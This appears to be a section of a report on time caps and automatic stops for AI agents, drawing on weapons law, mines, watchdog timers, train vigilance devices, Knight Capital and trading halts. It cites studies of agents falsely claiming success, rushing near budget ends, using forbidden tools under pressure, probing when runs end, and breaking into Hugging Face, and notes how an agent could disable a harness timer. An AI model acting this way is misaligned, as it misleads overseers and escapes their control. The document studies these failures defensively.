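In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and helps to develop it, called for new binding rules. It wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For the rest, the position, which the ICRC (2022) reprinted in a journal, recommends a combination of limits:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
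- on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- on the situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present
- on how people and the weapon work together, so that someone can supervise it, intervene in time and deactivate it.

The position is that duration and area should be limited to allow human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack". It doesn't set a number of hours. A single number would suit some attacks badly, since a commander might be able to predict what will happen in an hour over open sea better than in a minute in a crowded city. The ICRC (2026) repeated these limits in March 2026.

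### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the early meetings. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few of them can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any progress towards binding rules that year.

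The drafts nevertheless include limits on time and place. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. The number of engagements is similar to Osogami's count of actions. States should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can destroy or deactivate itself.

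The experts adopted a final report in September 2026, after some late cuts. In a transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that one paragraph was cut because some delegations rejected "shall" as too much like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others also weakened widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the limits on duration and area among the provisions removed or weakened, which suggests that they survived in some form.

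The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if they can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator stepping in. The law scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could cover a loose network in which a sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it, and the closest launcher fires. The combination could change from one attack to the next, so people might not know beforehand which machines belonged to the weapon. Counting the actions of cooperating software agents presents the same difficulty.

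The treaty's members met again in November to decide what to do with the report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 members did not authorise treaty negotiations because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed them. The members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. A campaign coalition had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it. No treaty yet limits how long an autonomous weapon may operate, and none is likely before 2029.

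### Why some states resist

The American argument is the most relevant to autonomy caps. In *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), the United States said it didn't want to codify conclusions that new technology would make obsolete. That is a strong objection to a fixed number, since a treaty that allowed 30 minutes of autonomous flight would let drones cover twice the distance once they flew twice as fast. The objection is much weaker against a duty to set a suitable limit for each attack, because the commander would take the drone's speed into account.

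Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The delegate also said such weapons could reduce the harm that war does to civilians. The ICRC replies in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* that states disagree about which limits the existing law implies. If one army thinks the law allows a drone to search for targets for an hour and another thinks it allows a week, both can claim to comply.

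According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the September report only on the understanding that it created no new legal standards and didn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also wanted to protect military research and industry. Its point about constant control is reasonable, but a time limit doesn't require such control, because a commander can set the limit at launch and leave the weapon alone until the limit expires.

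### The American military's own rule

The United States already applies such a limit to its own weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, was first issued in 2012 and required enough testing and training to give confidence that a weapon would complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. The January 2023 revision added geographic area and other operational constraints. If the weapon can't finish within those limits, it must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing.

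This is an autonomy cap with no fixed number, and reaching it leads to either a full stop or a checkpoint. The limit depends on the commander's intentions, so it can be seconds for a missile and hours for a drone over a remote battlefield. The department also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some supervised systems from this review, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks, where waiting for a person to approve each shot would take too long.

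A directive is easier to change than a treaty because the department can rewrite it without asking any other country. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. American diplomats therefore seem to object more to other governments having a say in limits on time and area than to the limits themselves.

### Mines that stop working

Amended Protocol II, an older rule that the convention's members adopted in 1996, does contain numbers. It regulates landmines, including those that aircraft or artillery scatter. A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, because whoever steps on it sets it off and no soldier chooses the victim. Scattered mines are especially dangerous because the army that dropped them may not know exactly where they landed.

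The protocol's technical annex requires manufacturers to build scattered anti-personnel mines with two mechanisms. The first makes the mine destroy itself, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. The second is a backup that deactivates the mine by irreversibly using up an essential part, such as the battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If the first mechanism only just meets its standard, the backup can fail in no more than

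0.001 ÷ 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%,

of the mines that remain. Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore still be intact after a month, but only ten could still be working after four.

Manufacturers can test how reliably mines deactivate. By the same rule as for agents' clean runs, if about 3,000 mines were tested and none still worked after 120 days, the result would support a rate of failure to deactivate below one in 1,000, provided that such failures were independent.

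The protocol sets no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines and requires effective mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Soldiers may also lay anti-personnel mines by hand without any self-destruct mechanism if they instead fence and mark the area, keep watch over it and clear the mines before they abandon it.

The best-known evidence from combat predates the protocol. In *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002), the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that American forces scattered nearly 118,000 self-destructing mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. A clearance company working in one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield later found almost 2,000 that hadn't destroyed themselves, about 1.7% of all the mines used. If each of the other six sectors had held as many, the total would have been about 14,000,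 or 12%, above the protocol's later limit of 10%. This estimate is uncertain because the mines weren't spread evenly, many landed in Iraq, and some may never have armed, in which case they wouldn't count toward the limit.

American officials have reported far better results in controlled tests, with almost no failures among tens of thousands of mines. Many of the leftover mines in Kuwait had probably stopped working when their batteries ran down, but the people clearing them couldn't tell a dead mine from a live one by sight and had to treat every mine as live.

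Most governments decided that limiting how long a mine stays active wasn't enough. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which more than 150 countries have joined, prohibits anti-personnel mines even if they self-destruct. A time limit reduces how many people encounter a mine, but a mine that expires after two weeks can still kill a child on the first day, because a child can trigger it just as a soldier can.

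### How far the comparison holds

The most useful idea to take from weapons law is that a limit should depend on what a person can foresee. The programmer with the overnight billing job can predict fairly well what an agent will do in an hour to a copy of one table, but would find it much harder to predict ten hours of work on a live system that customers are also changing. A cap based on this principle would be longer for the copy than for the live system, even with the same agent and task.

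Mines also show the value of stopping by default. A mine's battery runs down even if everyone forgets the minefield, and no enemy signal can recharge it. A company could get a similar effect by giving its agent a database password that expires after an hour. If the timer in the harness failed, the agent might keep running but could no longer change any records. As with the mine, the backup is valuable only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first mechanism, so the agent must not be able to renew the password. A sandbox that people monitor is the equivalent of the guarded fence, and a long run is less dangerous there.

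Stopping an agent doesn't undo its work, however. Any wrong totals it entered before its password expired will remain, and the programmer, like the people clearing Kuwait, may have to check every total to find them.

Physical distance protects people from a drone because the drone takes time to cover it. At 100 km/h, a drone needs an hour to reach a target 100 km away, so a time limit also limits the area it can attack. A software agent can reach a server on another continent in less than a second, so even a one-minute cap would hardly restrict where it could act. Restricting that requires a separate limit on the agent's scope.

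Mines can't make more mines. An army that scatters 10,000 knows the most it will have to deal with, and each mine's time limit starts when it lands. A software agent can start other agents, and each gets a new time limit unless the cap covers them all. A mine's abilities are also fixed. An old mine does in 30 days what it did in 1996, so the protocol's numbers still mean what they did then. A 30-day limit on software agents would allow far more work with each new model.

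Weapons and AI agents also have different buyers. Governments buy most weapons from a fairly small number of manufacturers, can insist on testing them first, and can punish soldiers who break the rules. Millions of civilians use AI agents, and many could remove a cap by changing a setting. Armies also benefit when their mines expire, because their own soldiers may need to cross the same ground. The General Accounting Office found that some American commanders in 1991 were reluctant to use mines, partly because they feared slowing or killing their own troops. A programmer who wants an agent to finish a billing job by morning has no comparable reason to want it to stop at 7 p.m.

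## Watchdog timers, dead-man switches and trading halts

Engineers have built automatic stops into computers, trains, mines and stock markets, and investigators have recorded in detail how some of those stops failed.

### How a watchdog timer works

A watchdog timer is a small circuit that restarts a computer when its program stops running properly. It works like this:

1. A counter starts at, say, one second and counts down on its own clock.
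2. Each time the program completes its main loop, it sends a signal that puts the counter back to one second.
3. If the program hangs, the signals stop and the counter reaches zero.
4. The circuit then resets the processor and the equipment connected to it, and the program starts afresh.

The circuit doesn't have to recognise what went wrong. It only has to notice that a signal is missing.

In *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (2011), the engineer Jack Ganssle describes how the spacecraft Clementine failed without a working watchdog timer. Its processor had a watchdog circuit, but the team left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer. In May 1994, Clementine had finished mapping the moon and was due to visit an asteroid when the processor locked up and fired the thrusters. The designers had written a timeout to shut the thrusters off, but it was software on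 the same processor, so it failed too. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes with no effect. A hardware reset finally worked, but by then Clementine was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute with almost no fuel and could not visit the asteroid.

The team later wished it had used the circuit, but noted that a simple watchdog might have missed this failure. A crashed program often keeps running from the wrong place in its code, and it may happen to send the signal that stops the watchdog from triggering.

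A windowed watchdog makes this less likely by also resetting the machine if a signal comes too early. One chip that Ganssle describes accepts signals only in the last quarter of each countdown. If a crashed program sent one signal per countdown at a random moment, its chance of hitting the window ten times in a row would be

0.25<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.000001, or about one in a million.

However, a program stuck in a regular loop could get the timing right every time.

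The classic fault in watchdog design occurs in programs that run several tasks at once. One task can keep running while the others hang, and if that task is the one that signals the watchdog, the machine never resets. Experts for people who sued Toyota said its electronic throttle had this weakness. EDN's *Toyota's killer firmware* explains that a routine that ran on every tick of a timer was enough to keep the watchdog from triggering a reset, whatever had happened to the other tasks.

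Ganssle's remedy is to count how often each task runs. A task that should run every 50 milliseconds, for example, should run about 20 times a second. The program signals the watchdog only if every task's count is within its normal range. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes a further development, the challenge-response watchdog, which sends the program a challenge and requires the correct response.

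Even a very good watchdog can't detect whether a program is doing the right thing. Ganssle points out that software can run on schedule with corrupt data. An agent that misread billing rules would likewise keep working at normal speed.

### Dead-man and vigilance devices on trains

A dead-man device stops a train if the driver collapses or leaves the controls. On Sydney's Tangara trains, the driver could hold a pedal in its middle position with one or both feet. Pressing too lightly or too hard applied the emergency brakes, much as a windowed watchdog timer trips if its reset signal arrives too early or too late.

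On 31 January 2003, a Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power until it overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. According to Research Data Australia, an inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of the driver's legs had kept the dead-man pedal in position.

The NSW Ministry of Transport's safety investigation, *Waterfall*, reports that once a driver had set the pedal, a force equal to the weight of only about 4 to 5.5 kg could hold it in place on the trains that investigators measured. An instructor had warned the rail authority in 1988 that the weight of a driver's legs could do this, and in 1991 the manufacturer accepted that it was theoretically possible for someone over 115 kg. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg, and investigators found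 no evidence that anyone had made the pedal safer in the intervening years.

Some drivers also seem to have bypassed the pedal on purpose by wedging a signal flag's stick between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks under the desks of all 29 randomly chosen cars they checked, though unofficial maintenance practices may explain some of the marks. Drivers had complained that the controls caused something like repetitive strain injury, which would have given them a reason to bypass the pedal.

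A vigilance device requires the driver to act periodically instead of applying steady pressure. If the driver does nothing for a while, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and finally applies the brakes. The Tangaras had no such device. A study for the inquiry concluded that a type already used on other trains would have prevented the Waterfall accident.

But drivers can answer an alarm without thinking. *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024), by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, describes an iron-ore train that ran into the back of another at 12 km/h near Port Hedland on 2 March 2024. Nobody was hurt. The driver had been sleeping badly and was on a fourth night shift in a row. The alarm sounded four times in the last few minutes before the collision, and each time the driver pressed a button or screen control to silence it. The driver remembered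 none of this and thought they must have had a microsleep.

The device's delay was also too long for a driver slowly approaching a stationary train. It applied the brakes 90 seconds after the driver's last response, an interval that might have been adequate on an open line. The driver answered the third alarm when the trains were 304 metres apart. If the driver had lost consciousness at that moment, the brakes would have come on only four seconds before the collision.

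Two earlier collisions followed a similar pattern. Haworth, Regan and Larsson describe freight trains that collided in New South Wales in 1997 after a crew passed signals at danger while still acknowledging the vigilance device. ATSB (2024) found that a tired driver's responses slowed over the 35 minutes before a 2019 collision. Slow responses still kept the brakes off, so the device did not act on the best evidence that the driver was in trouble.

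After the Port Hedland collision, the mining company BHP proposed making the intervals random and alternating the required response, so that drivers couldn't rely on muscle memory. Checkpoints that always look the same similarly encourage people to approve an agent's hundredth request without reading it.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because one of its trading systems had no automatic stop. The market regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes what happened.

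Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, when orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

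Power Peg originally stopped once it had filled an order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't test Power Peg again. The server therefore kept trading after it had filled each order. It made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back.

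Staff had warnings. Starting at about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9.30. Senior staff then saw a large position growing in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring software didn't display that limit, and exceeding it didn't stop any orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by

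($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second,

so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within the first second. A one-hour time limit would not have acted at all.

Knight's staff tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

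The law already required Knight to have automatic controls on the orders it sent. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under that rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost by not having the controls. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of its business. So a company can have a legal duty and a strong financial reason to install an automatic stop, and still not do it.

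European law now requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. It would avoid a delay like the one at Knight only if somebody used it quickly, and it can't reverse trades already executed.

### Halting a whole market

American exchanges also stop trading when the whole market falls too fast. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, drops 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading halts for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3.25 p.m.

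The exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as fear of Covid-19 spread. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times to the second:

| Date | Trading halted | Change by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

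The group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges and large trading firms, so they were partly judging their own system. On three of the four days, the market also closed down by more than the 7% that triggers a halt, and nobody can know how far it would have fallen without one. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* offers some more independent support. It found that prices moved more sharply just after trading resumed, but that buyers returned to the shares that had fallen hardest, and it judged the halts favourably overall.

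China's experience was much worse. On 1 January 2016, its regulators introduced a system that paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% and ended trading for the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1.12 p.m. and 7% by 1.33 p.m. On 7 January, it reached the first limit at 9.42 a.m. and the second at 9.58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system from the next day. Its spokesman said that the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", as Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported.

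Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it, because they won't be able to sell during it. Their selling pushes the price towards the trigger and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best evidence from China is Jian, Zhu and colleagues' *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, which studied second-by-second trading records for index futures, contracts that follow the index. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely and traders tried to trade more, but the supply of offers to trade with them didn't grow. The study found no such link between jumps and these levels in a comparison period before the halt rule existed. This pattern is consistent with traders rushing to get out before a halt. But the rule was in force for only four trading days, and the general price trend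 and ordinary volatility didn't change near the limits.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility does rise sharply near a halt, along with data that support it. Researchers disagree about what form the magnet effect takes, and Jian and colleagues note that several studies of other markets found no effect.

The Chinese limits were probably also too close together. After a 5% halt, the index had to fall only two more percentage points to end trading for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry when the market reopened. In the United States, the gap between the first two limits is six points, and none of the four halts in March 2020 was followed by a second halt that day. But the two markets differ in other ways. Kim, Suardi and Zhao point out in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*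 that individual investors dominate the Chinese market, and they may be quicker to panic than professional ones.

### Stopping on time or on evidence

A watchdog timer acts when its time runs out, while a trading halt takes effect when prices move too far. The difference is much like that between timed and triggered checkpoints, except that a trading halt responds to a measurement rather than a particular kind of action.

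A limit based on a measurement can stop an agent much sooner than a time limit if the measurement is well chosen. In the overnight billing job, the harness could compare the new total with last month's and stop the agent if they differed by more than 2%. An agent that began entering wrong totals at 6.40 p.m. might then stop within minutes instead of at 7 p.m. But if it overcharged half the customers and undercharged the rest by the same amount, the total would look normal and the agent would continue.

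Exchanges have an index that summarises the whole market every few moments. There is no equivalent measure of whether an agent's work is going well, so an agent also needs a time limit.

### What an agent cap needs in order to work

The failures of these devices suggest five conditions for a reliable automatic stop: the timer is independent of the system it monitors, the system stops if an expected signal doesn't arrive, stopping is safe, the trigger is hard to game, and someone competent handles the restart. A careful developer can meet the first two fairly easily, but the last two are much harder because they depend on people.

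Clementine's thruster timeout failed because it shared a processor with the program it was supposed to control. A timer in an agent's harness may have a similar weakness. The harness is separate from the model, but it often runs on the computer where the agent issues commands, so an agent with enough access could stop the timer or change its settings, even by accident. One of Carlini's agents killed its own loop by mistake, which ended the run. If it had killed a separate timer instead, it would have carried on without a limit. A timer on the provider's server, or on any machine the agent can't reach, avoids this.

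If an agent's database password expires after an hour and only a person can renew it, the agent loses access when nobody responds. If the reviewer fell asleep, for example, the agent could change no more records after the password expired. Europe's kill function and OpenAI's central halt system instead need a person or system to order a stop. Default settings also matter. Ganssle advises designers to make sure the watchdog still works if the factory forgets to fit an optional part. By that standard, scripted use of Claude Code is badly designed, because it has no turn limit if the user forgets to set one.

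A stationary train is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through a change may leave half of the billing records in the new format and half in the old. Databases address this with transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. The stop also has to cover everything the agent has started. Ganssle once saw a gauge that used gamma rays to measure hot steel. When its program crashed, the watchdog closed a lead shutter over the radiation source, but the crashed program then made the watchdog reopen it while an executive's head was in the way. Similarly, a script that an agent leaves running in the background could keep changing records after the agent has stopped.

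Gaming is the most serious weakness, because the person who answers the checkpoint often wants the run to continue. A script that types "continue" every hour defeats the check just as a flag stick wedged under a train driver's desk defeats a dead-man pedal. Like a windowed watchdog, a cap could reject an approval that comes too soon, such as three seconds after the agent presents 1,000 changed records. It could also vary the timing of its checks, as BHP proposed for its trains, or ask a question that the reviewer can answer only by looking at the work. A reviewer who doesn't care could still wait two minutes and guess. Each of these measures also makes honest reviewing more tiresome, which gives people another reason to bypass the checks.

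Restarting a machine is risky if nobody understands why it stopped. Ganssle describes a product with a fault that crashed its program up to several thousand times a second. The watchdog restarted the program so smoothly that nobody noticed the crashes, and customers thought the product had become slow. A harness that starts a new run as soon as the old one reaches its limit can hide a failing agent in the same way. The harness should record the reason for every stop, and after several stops for the same reason it should leave the agent off until a person has investigated.

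That person also needs practice, since Knight's staff made matters worse when they had to act quickly. American exchanges rehearse their halts. In 2022 the New York Stock Exchange proposed a rule, described in an SEC document, that would require it to join every industry-wide test and help write a report after any real halt. A company could rehearse with agents by stopping one partway through a copy of the billing job and checking whether the person on duty can work out which records it has changed.

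## How a cap could make things worse

A cap can cause harm even when it stops an agent on time. The agent may be halfway through a change that is dangerous to leave unfinished, or it may have cut corners because it was running out of time. These two problems have the best evidence. There is also some evidence that caps hide abilities and failures that appear only in longer runs, and that people move their work to wherever restrictions are weaker. Caps may also favor faster agents and larger steps, and lead people to drop better safeguards, but these concerns rest mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

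### Stops that leave a job half done

Suppose the billing agent has to turn off a firewall for two minutes to install an update. The company is protected before the update and better protected after it. But if the cap stops the agent during those two minutes, the firewall stays off until somebody arrives at 9 a.m.

Work that stops too early is often useless. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents wrote software tests with a limit of either 60 or 600 seconds. An average of 10.5% of their Java tests and 5.5% of their Python tests worked with the 60-second limit, compared with 92.4% and 91.4% with the 600-second limit. The agents needed to write each test, run it and repair it, and the shorter limit often stopped them before the repair. These results show that stopping agents too early can ruin most of their work, but they don't measure how often this is dangerous, since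 a broken test does no damage by itself.

An agent that takes over from a stopped one can make matters worse. ericfode, in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, summarises Anthropic's experience with agents that ran out of room in their context window, the amount of text a model can hold at once. Some left code broken and undocumented, and later agents saw the partial progress and declared the whole project finished. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a faulty setting caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Repeating a payment is worse than losing a few minutes to a repeated test, because the customer is charged twice.

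Companies have to prepare for interruptions anyway, because a power cut can halt an uncapped agent just as suddenly. A developer can divide the billing job into batches of 1,000 records, each of which leaves the system in working order, and undo any batch that doesn't finish. If a batch takes at most five minutes, the harness can stop starting new ones after the 55th minute, so the agent reaches a safe stopping point within the hour. A batch is harder to undo if it has effects outside the database. If it charged customers' cards, for example, the company would have to refund them.

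The company also needs a reliable record of what the agent did. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping an event log outside the harness, so that if the harness fails, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. But the log doesn't turn the firewall back on, so the harness also has to identify which steps belong together and let the agent start them only if it has time to finish them all.

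Most unsafe stops therefore result from poor design. The exception is a job with no safe stopping point within the limit, such as a three-hour conversion that can't be divided. Under a one-hour cap, the company must either forbid that job or exempt it. Researchers could find out how common such jobs are by stopping agents at random moments in copies of real systems and counting how often the result is worse than both the starting point and the finished job.

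### Haste when the budget is known

In 2025, developers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) gives it as one reason Cognition had to rebuild its coding agent, Devin, for the new model. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, says that the model took shortcuts and consistently underestimated how much room it had left, and that Cognition responded by enabling a larger context window. Anthropic instead replaced the agent with a fresh one that read the previous agent's notes. When Anthropic tried the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had disappeared and the replacements were "dead weight".

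These accounts don't say how often the model rushed. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested the effect of a known budget much more carefully. They had open-weight models repair faulty programs in 5,835 runs. The main comparison used 136 tasks, four times each under every condition, with a cap that allowed about two attempts:

| Condition | Runs that solved the task |
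|---|---|
| No cap, apart from a high hidden ceiling | 73.5% |
| Cap, agent not told | 53.5% |
| Cap, agent given an irrelevant sentence | 60.7% |
| Cap, agent told its budget | 57.9% |

The cap itself lowered performance by 20 percentage points. Agents told about the cap did 2.8 points worse than agents given an irrelevant sentence, but the uncertainty range was 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. A countdown after every turn made no clear difference either. Without the irrelevant sentence as a comparison, telling agents their budget would have seemed to improve performance by 4.4 points.

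This is good evidence that knowing the budget doesn't greatly change how well such models repair small programs. It is weak evidence about honesty or care, because the harness ran the tests and determined whether the agent had succeeded, so the agents had no tests to skip and nothing to gain from a false claim. Stronger models may also respond differently to limits. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), where agents write automated checks for software, raising the limit from 30 to 50 steps let two open-weight agents submit an answer on 95% of tasks, up from 68% and 77%. The limit made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol and hardly changed the quality of Claude Opus 5's checks.

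Experiments on pressure are more worrying. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models a safe tool and a forbidden tool for the same task. The safe tool always failed, and a series of messages increased the pressure, for example by moving a deadline from more than six months away to less than an hour away. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1% to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, deadlines were only one of six kinds of pressure. The figures with pressure also count any use of the forbidden tool over as many as 13 rounds, so some of the increase comes from models having more chances to use it.

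In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents goals that conflicted with the rules. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's compliance with the rules fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. In one case, an agent had to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying. When it found that no train would arrive in time, it decided to book a flight. It had refused to do so when the wording wasn't urgent.

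A cap needn't create that pressure. An agent that reaches its hourly limit can usually stop, wait for a review and continue, so the cap becomes a deadline only if the harness treats unfinished work as failure. But some haste might remain if training has rewarded finishing within a limit. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a known end to affect behavior. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models an agent that can continue only while it has budget left. As the end approaches, the agent needs a smaller reserve before it stops guarding against running out and pursues the highest expected reward.

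Agents sometimes falsely claim success even when they haven't reached a cap, so the effect of a cap has to be measured against that baseline. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents pursued long cases on behalf of patients, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped with work still to do, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Among 717 final reports that clearly claimed completion, 32% were false. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) also describes agents that did most of a task and declared it finished with plenty of time left.

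Hiding the budget does not reliably solve the problem. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found clues to the time, such as how long each tool took, in every transcript they examined. They also cite an investigation of agents, apparently from OpenAI's internal runs, in which the agents used an outside signal to probe when their runs would end.

It would be better to make it acceptable for an agent to give up. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ended a run as soon as the model predicted it couldn't finish within its budget. The rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used, and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The harness can also run the tests itself whenever a run stops, whatever the agent has reported.

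So haste seems to be more a fault of training and harness design than of caps themselves. Researchers could test this by giving current models the same long jobs with no cap, a hidden cap and a visible cap, then counting skipped tests and false claims. They should also compare a visible cap that ends the job with one that only pauses it.

### Abilities and failures that appear only in long runs

A cap can make an agent seem less capable than it is. In *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5% of a set of web tasks when limited to 100 steps and 76.5% when allowed 200. A company that had seen only the first figure would have underestimated the agent. Raising the cap would have improved its performance immediately, without a new model, and the same could happen with harmful tasks.

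The hidden ability isn't always so large. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work about 16 times as long on the same tasks, the score stayed the same on nearly two thirds of them.

Caps can also hide failures. OpenAI's early tests missed much of its long-running model's misbehaviour. Jiang and Tang found that trip-planning agents followed fewer of the rules when runs went past 50 steps, whereas standard tests often last 10 to 20 steps.

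Suppose that one in 500 runs longer than four hours ends in a serious failure that never occurs in shorter ones. If customers start ten such runs a day, the company can expect one failure about every 50 days. With a four-hour cap it will see none, and may conclude that longer runs are safe too. If it then removes the cap and customers start 5,000 long runs a day, it can expect

5,000 ÷ 500 = 10 failures on the first day.

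Supporters of limited deployment argue that a company should allow some long runs early, while there are few of them and people are watching. Real customers give agents messier jobs than testers do, and an agent doing those jobs has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI's experience supports this, since it discovered its model's problems while only its own staff had access. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also running in OpenAI's own tests. Allowing long runs to learn from them can harm outsiders if containment is weak.

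A company can get much of the benefit while keeping the cap for most customers by letting a small, closely monitored group run agents for longer and raising everyone's limit in steps. Opus 4.6 completed 50.5% of the *Odysseys* tasks within 120 steps, 59.5% within 150 and 67.0% within 180, so raising the cap in steps would have revealed its ability gradually. Test runs also help, since by the 3/N rule, about 1,500 independent long runs without a particular failure would put its rate below one in 500 with 95% confidence.

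A permanent cap that applied to everyone, including researchers, would delay learning how agents fail in long runs. A temporary cap with monitored exceptions would delay it much less. Companies could show how much less by publishing the failures they found in monitored long runs and those that appeared after they raised the limit. If the earlier failures predicted most of the later ones, the public would lose little by waiting for the higher limit.

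### Moving to models without caps

When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, its researchers seem to have shifted much of their work to other models. Those restrictions didn't limit run length, and the researchers could switch models more easily than most customers can. Still, this is evidence of what people did, not just of their incentives.

Someone who leaves a capped service for an open-weight model, or for a less careful provider, may also lose the provider's other safeguards, which made a great difference in OpenAI's tests. Suppose that a cap reduces the expected harm from each job by 40% for customers who stay, while those who leave double theirs. If a share m of the jobs moves, total harm is unchanged when

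0.6 × (1 − m) + 2m = 1, so m ≈ 29%.

The cap does more harm than good if a larger share moves. With safer alternatives, the break-even share would be higher.

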